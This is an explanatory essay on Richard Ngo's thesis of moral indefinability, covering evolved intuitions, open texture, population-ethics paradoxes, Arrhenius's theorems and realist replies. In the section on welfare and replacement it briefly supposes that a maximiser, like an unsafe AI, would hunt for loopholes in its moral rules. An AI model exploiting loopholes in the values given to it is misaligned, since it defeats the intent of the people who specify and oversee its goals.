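# Richard Ngo's case for moral indefinability, and what it means for the values given to AI

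## What moral indefinability means

Moral indefinability is the claim that no ethical theory can both give acceptable answers to every moral dilemma and have the qualities people now want in one, such as simplicity, precision and freedom from arbitrariness. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who worked on alignment and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI, introduced the term in *Arguments for moral indefinability* (2019). Despite its name, it is not G. E. Moore's thesis that nobody can analyse "good" into simpler terms, or Alfred Tarski's theorem that a rich enough formal language cannot define its own truth.

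The essay appeared on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, on 12 February 2019. It also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, and Ngo wrote it mainly for those readers. An automatic feed from his blog later posted it to LessWrong again by accident, and that copy drew a separate discussion. Ngo endorsed the essay's core intuitions but was "only moderately confident in the specific claims", and he noted that he had a degree in philosophy but was not a professional ethicist.

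The essay is about ethics and mentions AI only in passing. It is relevant to AI because developers must describe, in some form, the values or conduct they want from a system, and a complete, precise moral theory would be one way to do that.

### Theories as procedures

Ngo treats an ethical theory as a procedure that takes a moral claim, such as "it is wrong to lie to a dying friend about the prognosis", and endorses it, rejects it, or does neither. People judge such procedures by two sets of intuitions. Object-level intuitions are about what is right or good, such as "causing needless suffering is wrong". Meta-level intuitions are about what an ethical theory should be like, such as that it should apply impartial principles consistently and should not consist of self-serving exceptions.

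Either set is fairly easy to satisfy alone, but Ngo claims that no theory satisfies both. A long list of verdicts, one for each dilemma, could match a person's judgments about cases, but it would not be simple. The rule "always produce the most pleasure" is simple and impartial, but it recommends some things that most people find monstrous.

Ngo's claim is relative to the virtues that "we currently desire", so people could later want something different, and he expects that they will have to. Ethics, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes it, typically involves a back-and-forth between intuitions about particular cases and general principles that explain and revise them. Often people revise the intuition about the case. For example, someone feels that a stranger's suffering matters less because the stranger lives far away, finds no impartial principle to support the feeling, and tries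 to discount it. Ngo accepts that such revisions happen, but he predicts that at some point people will have to revise their meta-level intuitions instead, because the only theories that fit those will violate object-level intuitions that people cannot give up. He bases this on how human moral intuitions evolved and on the blurred edges of the concepts they rely on.

A reader on LessWrong agreed with most of this but thought it an open question whether people would give up their intuitions about simplicity and non-arbitrariness or the moral intuitions that conflict with them. Both kinds are malleable, and no obvious principle separates them. Simplicity and non-arbitrariness may also be ill-specified, since people disagree about what counts as arbitrary. The wish for a simple, non-arbitrary ethics also motivates some people, including the reader, who felt it was part of what made it possible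 to go "all-in" on altruism. Ngo agreed that such intuitions are strong and tied to motivation, but replied that "suffering is bad" is strong and motivating too, and that the relevant question is what a person would do if forced to choose between that and simplicity.

That reply shows that the object-level intuition could win, but not that it would win for everybody. At least one of Ngo's friends, whose argument with him is discussed below, reported the opposite ranking. So the prediction that "we" will revise our standards for theories is partly a guess about psychology. The underlying incompatibility, if it exists, doesn't depend on that guess.

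### Incompleteness, vagueness and arbitrariness of scope

Ngo lists three properties that people might have to accept, at least occasionally, in an ethical theory.

A theory is incomplete when, for some claim, it endorses neither the claim nor its negation, even though the choice between them matters morally. Suppose a woman must decide whether to move her father, who has dementia, into a care home he once begged her never to use. An incomplete theory might endorse neither "she should move him" nor "she should not". The definition requires that the choice matter morally because a theory doesn't need a verdict on trivial questions, such as which socks she should wear.

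A moral theory is vague in Ngo's sense if it endorses an imprecise claim but rejects every way of making it precise, which is a stronger condition than ordinary fuzziness. For example, "Parents should give a ten-year-old a reasonable amount of freedom" seems right, but any exact rule about distances, hours and permitted companions will forbid something harmless or allow something reckless. Making the rule longer only changes which cases it gets wrong.

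Ngo first called his third property "contradiction", meaning that the theory endorses both a claim and its negation. He conceded that this label was provocative, because anyone can remove a contradiction by adding exceptions, and suggested "arbitrariness of scope" instead. A theory has this property when there are strong arguments for conflicting conclusions and it uses an unprincipled criterion to decide which situations each conclusion applies to. His example is a theory that uses one set of principles when fewer than N lives are at stake and a different set otherwise. Suppose N is 1,000, and the first set forbids killing an innocent person to save others while the second requires it. The theory then forbids the killing when it would save 999 people and requires it when it would save 1,000. This is consistent, but nothing about the number 1,000 explains why the morality of killing should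 change there.

Families face a milder version of this problem when a relative borrows money. "Relatives shouldn't keep accounts with one another" and "people should pay back what they borrow" are both plausible principles, but here they conflict. A household may resolve the conflict by treating anything under £200 as a gift. That rule is useful, but no one would claim it was a discovery about ethics.

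When the LessWrong reader suggested that the notion of "one ethics" would have to be abandoned, Ngo answered that he was not very attached to it. He cared more about having one process for producing moral judgments, and he pointed out that a single process can be a piecewise function, which applies different formulas to different inputs. This makes the demand for unity very easy to meet, because almost any set of principles counts as one process if someone specifies when each principle applies. Ngo's claim therefore depends mainly on whether there is a justification for applying different principles in different cases.

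### Facts or tastes

How surprising Ngo's claim sounds depends on whether one accepts moral realism. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, so that slavery would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. Moral anti-realists deny that such facts exist. Ngo argues from an anti-realist perspective, and he guesses that the core disagreement over his claim is whether moral claims are more like facts or more like preferences and tastes. If they are like tastes, his claim is close to mundane, because nobody expects a simple and principled theory of exactly which foods a person enjoys. Realists will find his claim harder to accept, since they usually expect a moral question to have a correct answer whether or not anyone can find it.

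Ngo later described the same contrast as a spectrum. In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), he defined moral progress as reformulating one's values in terms of a better account of what the world contains. People towards the anti-realist end think such progress could have many outcomes, while people towards the realist end expect a few, or perhaps just one. Many of his first readers probably leaned anti-realist already. In *Realism and Rationality* (2019), Ben Garfinkel observed that members of the rationalist community around LessWrong fairly often identify as anti-realists, and argued that this was in tension with some of the community's other commitments.

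### Where the idea came from

Much of the material is already in Ngo's *Utilitarianism and its discontents* (2017), a blog post from sixteen months earlier. Ngo begins by describing moral intuitions as an evolved "hodge-podge", and he strongly doubts that any ethical framework can avoid violating at least one that people cherish. His remedy at the time was to use different kinds of moral thinking in different domains. Virtues such as honesty and kindness should govern personal relationships. Firm rules, like those against theft and murder, should govern dealings with society at large. Consequences should decide high-stakes questions that the rules don't cover, including which rules to have. Ngo thinks problems arise when one kind of thinking is used in another's domain. For example, he says breakfast in bed would not be nearly as nice if his partner made it for the benefit of society in general.

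This theory appears to apply different principles on either side of a line, and in 2017 Ngo defended the line by arguing that letting virtues and rules govern their own domains itself leads to better consequences. That argument doesn't settle where the line falls. He wrote that almost everyone accepts that killing innocents can be justified when millions of lives are at stake, so the only remaining issue is "how much lower the actual ratio should be". He didn't say how anyone would settle the ratio. It closely resembles the N in his 2019 essay, where he used such a threshold as his example of an arbitrary criterion.

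The rest of the 2017 post is about utilitarianism, the family of theories on which the best action is the one that produces the most welfare, counting everyone it affects. Hedonic utilitarians define welfare as happiness and the absence of suffering. Ngo objected that this would favour hooking people up to machines that stimulate their pleasure circuits until they had no further need for rational thought. Preference utilitarians define welfare as people getting what they want. This avoids the problem with the machines, since most people don't want such a life, but it leaves no good way to deal with preferences that can change. If all satisfied preferences count equally, the best policy might be to instil trivial ones in people everywhere, such as a passionate wish to have their books in alphabetical order, and then satisfy them.

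Ngo concluded that maximising any quantity probably leads to some extreme, and that people intuitively recoil from extremes. He therefore saw no reason to believe in a "best" quantity to maximise, and he settled for a loose notion of welfare as the thing that good lives contain more of than bad ones. In the 2019 essay, he names two problems as its original inspiration, how to define welfare and what goes wrong when someone maximises it. In 2017 he still wanted consistent principles that fit as many important intuitions as possible, but in 2019 he questioned the demand for such principles.

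Between the two, Ngo had an argument with a friend. In September 2018 (the date given by the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*), he coined the phrase "realism about rationality" for a mindset he distrusted. Physicists can describe momentum with exact equations. Biologists use the concept of evolutionary fitness all the time, but none of them can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Realists about rationality, in Ngo's sense, think reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness. He listed ideas that come naturally to them, including that some types of moral reasoning are just correct and that contradictory preferences are very bad even when they do no visible harm.

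In the argument about morality that prompted the post, Ngo said that evolution had left people with a jumble of intuitions, so it was fine to accept some contradictions among their moral preferences. The friend replied that this was like having an intuition that 51 is prime (it is 3 times 17) and adopting it as an axiom. Ngo answered that morality is less like mathematics than like having tastes in food and also preferring that they be consistent, and that a person whose tastes are strong enough may ignore the preference for consistency. The friend's own preferences about how to reason were much stronger than any preference about particular cases, and the friend thought that a contradiction would wreck the thinking of a far more intelligent mind. Ngo doubted that a smarter mind had to be so unified, and also that there was one correct way to scale a person up into such a mind.

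The arithmetic analogy fails if morality has no equivalent of multiplication, meaning a check that can show an intuition is mistaken regardless of how anyone feels about it. Whether morality has such a check is close to what realists and anti-realists disagree about, so neither speaker could win the argument with an analogy alone.

Ngo has since moved a long way towards his friend's view. In a comment on Alex_Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), a LessWrong post on the theory of intelligent agents, he wrote that his position had changed dramatically and that he now basically endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism. He added that ethics should be treated much more like physics. He did not explicitly retract moral indefinability there, and a person could think ethics is open to rigorous study and still expect that study to find no complete theory. But the 2019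 essay drew on the comparison with tastes, which Ngo no longer seems to favour.

### Neighbouring ideas

One reader asked how moral indefinability would look different from "defining morality is hard". If the problem is only hard, it has a solution that more work may find. Ngo takes seriously Derek Parfit's point that secular ethics is a young subject with much progress still to come, but he sees no principled reason why anyone should be able to complete it. The lack of a satisfactory theory today fits either view. Ngo's view would gain support if repairs to theories kept fixing one dilemma but conflicting with a moral judgment elsewhere, or if several repairs were available and nobody had a good reason to prefer any of them.

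Moral indefinability also differs from moral uncertainty. A person who is 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% confident in a theory of duties usually assumes that there is a right answer and is unsure what it is. If Ngo is right, someone could know every relevant fact and argument and still have no theory that meets all the criteria. A person can also be uncertain whether moral indefinability is true, as Ngo was.

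Another reader wondered whether the claim was just Eliezer Yudkowsky's slogan that value is complex. Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, argues that no short formula captures what humans care about. A very long specification might still be complete and exact, but Ngo doubts that too. In reply, he pointed to the part of his essay where he disputes whether the missing precision could come from idealised reflection, meaning the conclusions a better-informed and more thoughtful version of a person would reach.

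Moral particularists hold that sound moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles, because a consideration that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. Asked about this view, Ngo called it "relevant and fairly similar", with perhaps a different emphasis. But a particularist may think that every case has a definite right answer which a sensitive judge can see, while Ngo denies that a moral theory will always provide one. He is also more sympathetic to principles. He thinks that almost everyone should pay much more attention to utilitarian ideas, including the enormous value of the far future, and objects only to the assumption that anyone can define such value precisely.

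Ngo later added a note to the essay saying that readers had pointed out similarities to particularism and pluralism, and that incomparability also seemed relevant. Pluralists believe in several basic values, none of which reduces to the others. A pluralist could still reject indefinability by proposing an exact formula for weighing liberty against welfare, though Ngo would expect any such formula to go wrong somewhere. Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good, as some philosophers say of a life in music and a life in medicine. Incomparability would explain some of the incompleteness Ngo expects, but not why a theory should change its principles at N lives.

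## The arguments from evolution, vague concepts and conflicting intuitions

Ngo argues for moral indefinability from the evolution of moral intuitions, the vagueness of moral concepts, and a list of intuitions that he doubts any acceptable theory can combine. A reader can accept or reject the steps of each argument separately.

### Evolved intuitions

The evolutionary argument runs roughly as follows:

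1. Evolution gave people intuitive responses to certain kinds of situations, not a complete procedure for deciding what to do.
2. Many selection pressures shaped those responses, and some pulled in opposite directions.
3. Principles that people generalise from such responses may therefore give useless or inconsistent answers to very unfamiliar problems.
4. Many current dilemmas are very unfamiliar, because they involve far more people or far more extreme trade-offs than our ancestors faced.
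5. People can adjust their principles to cover these dilemmas, but some adjustments conflict with intuitions that make sense in ordinary life, and others come in several versions with no good reason to prefer one.
6. So some dilemmas will have no answer that is both acceptable and principled.

The first two premises are fairly safe. A manager whose nephew applies for a job feels both loyalty to family and a duty to be fair to the other applicants, and each feeling could plausibly have helped our ancestors cooperate. Upbringing, law and argument also shape people's intuitions, but they probably make those intuitions more varied.

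The third and fourth premises need a qualification, because a large problem isn't always a hard one. In *Utilitarianism and its discontents*, Ngo pointed out that some benefits, such as ending extreme poverty, are so large that they would be worth pursuing under any reasonable definition of happiness. Scale makes a problem harder when principles that agree in smaller cases start to conflict. Someone whose neighbour's kitchen is flooding knows roughly what to do by instinct, but instinct is little help in dividing a flood-defence budget between people alive now and people who will be born in 2200.

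The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth premise. Moral intuitions could have an untidy evolutionary origin and still fit a tidy theory. People's instinctive expectations about moving objects also evolved for a narrow range of conditions, and physicists still found exact laws, although they had experiments to correct those expectations. The evolutionary argument gives reason to expect that some moral principles will fail, but Ngo needs actual dilemmas to show that nobody can repair them.

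### Open texture

His second argument is about the concepts that moral intuitions use:

1. Moral intuitions rely on concepts such as life, contentment and boredom.
2. These concepts have open texture, meaning that their existing use doesn't settle how they apply to every new case.
3. So there is often no uniquely correct way to define them exactly.
4. A precise and complete moral theory would need exact definitions.
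5. So such a theory is probably out of reach.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in *Verifiability* (1945). He imagined a creature that seems to be a cat but later grows to a gigantic size. The ordinary use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether the creature is still a cat. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people already apply it inconsistently to some shades, and a stricter rule could fix that. Open texture is the possibility of cases that nobody has thought of, and no rule can provide for all of them in advance.

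Ngo's example of a table, which shades into desks, benches and big flat rocks on stilts, is mostly ordinary vagueness. A concept with blurred edges can still be clear in nearly all other cases. People can also draw an exact line where none exists. Many countries set the voting age at 18, and most people accept the rule although nobody thinks 18 is the only correct age. This exposes a gap between the third and fourth premises, because a precise theory needs an exact definition but not a uniquely correct one. To prove that a moral concept is vague in his strong sense, Ngo would have to show that every exact definition has unacceptable results, and the existence of several reasonable definitions doesn't show that.

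The definition of death is a better example of open texture. Before ventilators, a person whose brain had died soon lost their heartbeat too, so nobody had to decide which of the two mattered. Once machines could keep the heart beating, doctors and legislators had to choose, because the old concept didn't settle which one mattered. Many chose the brain, and many people accept that answer. The example therefore supports the view that ethics will always need additions more than the view that no version of ethics can be acceptable.

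Borderline cases matter more when a theory adds up welfare across huge numbers of them. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, considers whether a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees "prefers" that temperature. He is willing to give its preference an extremely tiny weight, and thinks it is probably better to thwart ten million thermostats than to let one mouse shiver for 30 seconds. But if the weight is above zero and adds up without limit, some larger number of thermostats will outweigh the mouse. If the weight is zero, there must be a cut-off somewhere between thermostats and mice. Tomasik says that how broadly to extend the notion of a preference is "up to our hearts to decide", but that decision could determine what such a theory recommends.

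### The mere addition paradox

Ngo's third argument is that certain intuitions clash, usually because some concern small-scale situations and others large-scale ones. His best-known example comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist:

1. On a small scale, it doesn't make things worse to add people whose lives are worth living, and it makes things better to share welfare equally if the total also rises.
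2. On a large scale, a world in which everybody's life is barely worth living is worse than a world with fewer people who all flourish.
3. The same principles should apply on both scales.
4. Repeated use of the small-scale principles leads to the conclusion that the large, drab world is better.
5. So people must give up something, and Ngo suspects that it should be the demand for a theory that settles everything by uniform principles.

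Suppose ten people have a welfare of 100 each, for a total of 1,000. We then add ten people at 10, whose lives are worth living but much less good. The original ten lose nothing, and the total rises to 1,100. Next, we give everyone an equal welfare of 60, which raises the total to 1,200 and the average from 55 to 60. If the first step doesn't make things worse and the second makes them better, a population of 20 people at 60 seems better than one of ten people at 100.

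The process can be repeated. Each round doubles the population by adding people at a tenth of the current welfare level, then brings everyone to 0.6 of that level. Total welfare grows by a fifth each time.

| Rounds | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 40 | 36 | 1,440 |
| 5 | 320 | 7.8 | 2,488 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 0.6 | 6,192 |

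After ten rounds, 10,240 people have lives barely worth living, and each round looked like an improvement. Derek Parfit, who discovered the paradox, named this result the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

One might object to the step that adds people, since it introduces inequality. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (2022), uses a principle that is harder to reject. His argument shows that no ranking of populations can meet all four of these conditions, other things being equal:

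- **Dominance Addition.** It is better to raise the welfare of everyone in a population and also add people whose lives are worth living.
- **Inequality Aversion.** Take any number of people at a high level of welfare, and any two lower levels. There is some number of people at the lowest level such that it would be better for everyone, the best off included, to be at the middle level.
- **Transitivity.** If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X is better than Z.
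- **Avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion.**

The proof can take two steps, starting again with ten people at 100. The first step raises them to 101 and adds 2,000 people at 1, which is an improvement by Dominance Addition. The second puts everyone at 2, which raises the total from 3,010 to 4,020. Inequality Aversion implies that this is an improvement if enough people are at 1, and if 2,000 aren't enough, some larger number will be. By transitivity, a large population at 2 is better than ten people at 100, and the same reasoning works for any starting population.

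Rejecting Dominance Addition avoids this proof, but Arrhenius has proved six main theorems of this kind, and only two of them use that condition, according to the chart in *Reconstructing Arrhenius*. Saying that nobody can measure welfare exactly doesn't help much either, because Arrhenius's *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* proves a version that assumes much less about measurement than earlier results did. Carlson's *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* (2015) reports that Arrhenius is inclined to conclude that no satisfactory theory exists.

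### What the theorems leave open

The theorems prove that people must give up at least one plausible condition, but not that they must give up precision or simplicity. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their total welfare, is both precise and simple, and it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) defends accepting that conclusion and argues that several distorting factors may influence the intuition against it. People can also reject the idea that adding happy people is an improvement. Simon Knutsson, another philosopher, thinks that a few older works already contain much of the answer to population ethics. In one of them, Clark Wolf ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain. On that ranking, an extra life that contains some misery can make the world worse even if it is well worth living. Huemer and Wolf each give up an object-level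 intuition to keep an orderly theory.

A messier theory wouldn't necessarily preserve more intuitions. The two-step proof needs only three worlds. In the first, ten people have a welfare level of 100. In the second, ten people are at 101 and a crowd is at 1. In the third, everyone is at 2. Many people are inclined to think that the second is better than the first, the third better than the second, and the first better than the third. These judgments form a cycle. Using different principles at different scales doesn't remove the cycle, and leaving one comparison undecided means withdrawing one of the judgments.

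Ngo's diagnosis fits the ten-round version better. People are confident about adding and levelling because they imagine small numbers and good lives, and they have to continue to the tenth round only if they insist on uniform principles. Someone could accept the first few rounds and refuse the rest, which would respect both the small-scale and the large-scale intuitions. But the stopping point would be arbitrary, because no round differs from the one before in any way that seems to matter.

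In a 2017 response to Arrhenius, Ngo said that people should treat ethics more like science, where the best theories often contradict some observations, than like logic, where a single contradiction ruins a system. But when scientists tolerate such a contradiction, they usually keep the theory and look for a better one, rather than infer that the laws of nature are imprecise. A moral philosopher could do the same.

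### Parfit's appeal to imprecision

In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit tried to avoid that conclusion by arguing that very different things are often only imprecisely comparable, even for someone who knows all the facts. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, which might be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. Yet being the less successful writer is worse than being the more successful one. "Not worse than" is therefore not transitive, although "better than" still is. So if each small loss in quality of life and gain in population produces a world that is merely not worse than the one before, it doesn't follow that the final world is as good as the first.

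But levelling often looks like a clear improvement. Parfit compared two worlds with the same number of people. In the first, some people are at 101 and a million times as many are at 95. In the second, everyone is at 99. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, he had to deny that the second world is better. He suggested that the two are imprecisely equal, because the best things in life would be slightly worse at 99 than at 101. He admitted that this isn't plausible in itself, but thought it less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion.

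Arrhenius replied that the best things in life needn't get worse. People could have 60 splendid years followed by 20 years of horrible suffering, so that their lives as a whole are barely worth living. A world full of such people has lost none of the best things, so Parfit's appeal to lost quality doesn't block the argument that leads to it. If the people in a second, equally large world have only potatoes and muzak but are all slightly better off overall, that world must be better than the first. So if the argument leads to the first world, it also leads to the second.

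Parfit's proposal gives Ngo some support, because it shows how a serious theory could do without a precise scale of value. But it keeps the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion by giving up another intuition, about levelling. It also treats imprecision as part of the truth about value, so it doesn't depend on an anti-realist comparison between values and tastes.

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 other philosophers, economists and demographers deny that a minimally adequate theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. They also deny that its derivation from plausible principles is a reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, which comes close to directly rejecting Ngo's use of the paradox. Their reasons differ. Some think that people can't grasp very large numbers, or that they mistake lives barely worth living for bad ones. Others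 doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for anyone to evaluate the conclusion, which is more or less Ngo's point about open texture.

Parfit had already answered the point about large numbers. He wrote that even if people can't imagine billions of lives, they can understand the belief that no number of drab lives would be better. Near the end of his career, however, he called some of his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because an implausible conclusion isn't enough reason to reject a strong argument for it. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum rightly objected that the joint paper reports agreement more than it argues for it. Spears (2021), who co-wrote the paper, replied that it takes a substantive position. It does, but the number of people who signed it can't settle which intuition to abandon.

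### Ngo's other clashes

Ngo briefly lists several more clashes. One involves the person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. This explains why killing a child is terrible while not having one is fine. But most people also think that human extinction would be terrible, even if it happened because everybody chose not to have children. Ngo's solution in 2017 was to let governments favour a large and happy future without giving any individual a duty to have children.

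Ngo thinks people are glad their ancestors couldn't impose their values on them, but would probably be disgusted by the values of their own descendants. He sees no clear distinction between moral progress and arbitrary drift, so he can't simply recommend allowing progress and preventing drift.

His remaining examples mostly concern a lack of guidance from intuitions, rather than conflict between them. If the universe contains infinitely many happy people, saving a million more leaves the total infinite, so we can't use ordinary addition to explain why saving them was worthwhile. People who divide their confidence between moral theories face a similar problem, because the theories have no common unit. One proposal, variance normalisation, rescales each theory's scores so that they are equally spread out. Ngo feels almost no moral force from arguments this abstract, and he isn't sure why he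 should care about them, apart from an instinct towards definability. This is evidence that his intuitions don't settle these questions, but it doesn't show that the questions have no answer, since mathematicians often reach correct results that nobody finds intuitive.

### Welfare and replacement

How to define welfare was one of the two problems that prompted the essay. Ngo had been moving slowly towards the hedonic definition, because every attempt to say exactly which preferences count seemed to go wrong. Most people feel they should keep a deathbed promise, for example, but few would want the preferences of billions of dead people to determine today's laws about homosexuality. Preferences can also depend on false beliefs. If there is no heaven, nobody can satisfy a devout woman's wish to reach it. A version of her who knew this might want such different things that satisfying those wishes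 would hardly benefit the real woman.

Tomasik imagines a pig whose overriding desire is to be tortured, though it gets no pleasure from it. Defenders of the preference view usually reply that what counts is what the pig would want after idealised reflection. Tomasik has some sympathy with this reply but concedes that there are many ways to idealise, which may give very different results.

The hedonic definition avoids these puzzles, but it runs into the problem of maximisation:

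1. Some things are good, and it is always better for there to be more of them.
2. So if an exact measure of those things exists, the best world is the one with the highest score.
3. On any exact measure, the world with the highest score would be unacceptable.
4. So people must give up either the exact measure or the idea that more is always better.

The replacement argument supports the third premise. Suppose ten people have a welfare of 80 each, and someone can painlessly kill them and create ten others at 81. The total rises from 800 to 810, so a utilitarian who counts only total welfare must approve. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, describes a version in which the killer replaces everyone on Earth. He argued that traditional utilitarians apply a double standard if they reject negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering, because it would endorse destroying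 the world, since their own theory faces a similar objection.

A preference utilitarian can reply that the victims want to live. But if that wish is simply added up with everyone else's, enough satisfied wishes among the replacements will outweigh it. A person-affecting utilitarian can object to replacing the victims because the replacements don't lose anything if nobody creates them, but then has trouble explaining why it would be bad if humanity died out because people stopped having children.

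The third premise is still a generalisation from a few measures. A theory could also keep an exact measure and add a rule against killing. That would block this case, but not one in which someone quietly sterilises the current population and raises happier people to replace it. Ngo predicts that each new rule will leave another loophole. He thinks humans aren't built to be maximisers, and that a true maximiser would look for such loopholes, much as an unsafe AI might.

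### More, but not the most

Ngo answers that utilitarianism points in the right direction, towards "lots of good things", and that people can move that way without going as far as possible. His loose notion of welfare combines preferences, pleasant experiences and some personal criteria.

He developed this in *Scope-sensitive ethics* (2021), which defines scope-sensitivity in two parts. A scope-sensitive person endorses actions expected to produce more of what is intuitively valuable in individual lives, such as happiness, or less of what is intuitively bad, such as betrayal. They also tend to endorse such actions much more strongly when the effects are much larger. Because this is only a tendency, they can have other commitments, such as refusing to kill and replace people or caring more about a sister than a stranger. Someone who follows the rule "try to save the world, if it's in danger"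 might in practice be nearly as scope-sensitive as a utilitarian, even if they also refuse to lie.

This is enough to guide many choices. If a charity can cure 100 children of a disease or use the same money to cure 10,000, we can see which is better without defining welfare. But in such cases the scope-sensitive person does what a maximiser would do. Given a third option that cures 11,000, they would presumably take it, and someone who always prefers more to less will end up choosing the most. To stop earlier, they need a constraint, a threshold or some point at which further gains no longer count. Ngo doesn't say where that point is. He thinks that saying so would bring back the problems he wants to avoid, and he acknowledges that people might add so many exceptions that they never have to act.

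Perhaps the missing details rarely matter. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears point out in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (2020) that all the rival theories might recommend the same climate policy, so governments could act without resolving the paradoxes. Ngo likewise thinks that people can often do well enough without solving fundamental moral problems. However, Arrhenius and Stefánsson observe in *Population ethics under risk* (2025) that most policies that affect population size have uncertain results. Theories that agree about the likely outcome may therefore still disagree about which risks to take. In 2017 Ngo himself also gave a reason not to set the extreme cases aside, which was that the future of humanity will probably be one of them.

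## Replies from realists, systematizers and defenders of idealised reflection

Most of the direct replies to Ngo are comments on his essay. Moral realists, and philosophers who trust general principles over judgments about cases, developed their arguments against other opponents, so their arguments apply to his only indirectly. Defenders of idealised reflection answered him directly because he attacked their view in the essay.

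### Ignorance or indeterminacy

If there are moral facts, we may lack a satisfactory moral theory only because nobody has found it yet. Mathematicians spent more than 350 years looking for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and few of them concluded from the delay that the theorem was neither true nor false. A realist can likewise hold that some plausible intuition about population ethics must be false, and that the impossibility theorems narrow down which one.

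*Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, a blog post defending realism, gives two reasons to think there are moral facts we could be ignorant of. The first is that dinosaurs tore each other's throats out long before anybody had moral beliefs, and it seems obvious that their agony was bad. The second is that people who wonder whether eating meat is wrong seem to be trying to discover an answer, not invent one. But Ngo's doubts concern unclear cases, and the dinosaurs' agony could be bad as a matter of fact even if there is no fact about whether ten flourishing people are better than a million people with drab lives.

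The realist David Enoch, whom Garfinkel quotes in *Realism and Rationality*, makes the argument from deliberation more cautiously. He imagines a law student who can't decide whether to join a law firm or study philosophy. The student weighs money, happiness, political influence and a father's disappointment, and this deliberation feels like looking for the best choice. Enoch claims only that the student assumes some answers are better than others. He allows that the answers may be very vague or partly indeterminate, so his view is compatible with much of what Ngo says.

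Other realists have defended indeterminate moral facts. Russ Shafer-Landau, in *Ethical Disagreement, Ethical Objectivism and Moral Indeterminacy* (1994), argued that someone who believes in objective moral truth can accept that some moral questions have no determinate answer. Miriam Schoenfield went further in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (2016), arguing that robust realists, who think moral facts are independent of people's attitudes and language, should conclude that the moral facts themselves are vague. For example, it is fine for a parent to collect a child from school ten seconds late, but not three hours late without warning, and no particular second seems to make the difference. Schoenfield argued that robust realists can't adequately explain this by saying that the word "wrong" is imprecise or that there is a sharp line nobody can find.

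If she is right, a perfectly precise theory would misdescribe morality. Realists would then have to stop demanding precision. Ngo also predicts that people will stop demanding it, but for the opposite reason. Realists could still expect a simple, principled theory of the vague moral facts.

Ronald Dworkin's objection is harder for Ngo to answer. In *Objectivity and Truth* (1996), Dworkin distinguished uncertainty from indeterminacy. Someone who finds the arguments about abortion evenly balanced is entitled to say "I don't know". The claim that there is no right answer goes further and contradicts both sides, so Dworkin thought it needed a moral argument of its own. One of Ngo's readers missed this distinction and suggested that realists should accept Ngo's position because nobody can be certain about moral facts, but that is only a reason for realists to be uncertain.

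Ngo's general arguments don't meet Dworkin's standard, because they concern where intuitions come from and how concepts work, and don't show that the moral considerations leave any particular dilemma open. An anti-realist can reply that Dworkin misplaces the burden of proof. If only people's values can settle a moral question, and they don't settle it, nothing else can. Ngo can also fall back on his exact claim, which is about theories. Every dilemma might have a right answer even if no simple, precise theory produces all those answers.

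### Values and better concepts

In *Science-informed normativity*, Ngo describes a spectrum from anti-realism to realism, based on how much people's values would converge as their ontologies improve. An ontology, in his sense, is the set of concepts someone uses to understand the world. For example, people have explained disease first by curses, then by miasmas, and now by bacteria. When people abandon a concept, they have to restate any values that depended on it.

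In his example of convergence, an egoist cares only about their own pleasure, while a hedonic utilitarian cares about everybody's. Both come to accept Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree, so the egoist can no longer think in terms of one "future self". The utilitarian's values hardly change, but a reasonable egoist will start to care somewhat about people who are "partially them", which brings their values closer to the utilitarian's.

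His example of divergence involves two people who make large sacrifices to avoid coercing others. Both come to see themselves as collections of subagents that care about different things, such as career, relationships and morality. One decides that it isn't coercion for the moral subagent to pressure the others with guilt, and goes on forcing themselves to do the right thing. The other decides that it is, and gives their moral subagent less power. They started with nearly the same values, and neither made an obvious mistake.

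These examples show that both outcomes are possible, but not which is more common. What they show also depends on what counts as a reasonable way to restate a value. A person could always pretend that the old concepts still worked, and keep valuing souls after they stopped believing in them. So Ngo asks whether standards of rationality converge too, and he is much more optimistic about that than about morality. Results in probability theory, game theory and related fields increasingly constrain how a rational agent can behave. For example, someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability may accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

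Someone might admit to being irrational and not care. The usual answer is "you lose", and Ngo thinks this answer gets stronger as the world gets bigger. Suppose two people care only about wealth, and the more patient one's fortune grows 1% a year faster. After a century the patient one is nearly three times as rich, and the other may not mind. After a millennium the ratio is about 20,000, which is harder to dismiss. But this argument works only on people who already want wealth. It is about how to pursue a goal, so it doesn't count against a consistent egoist.

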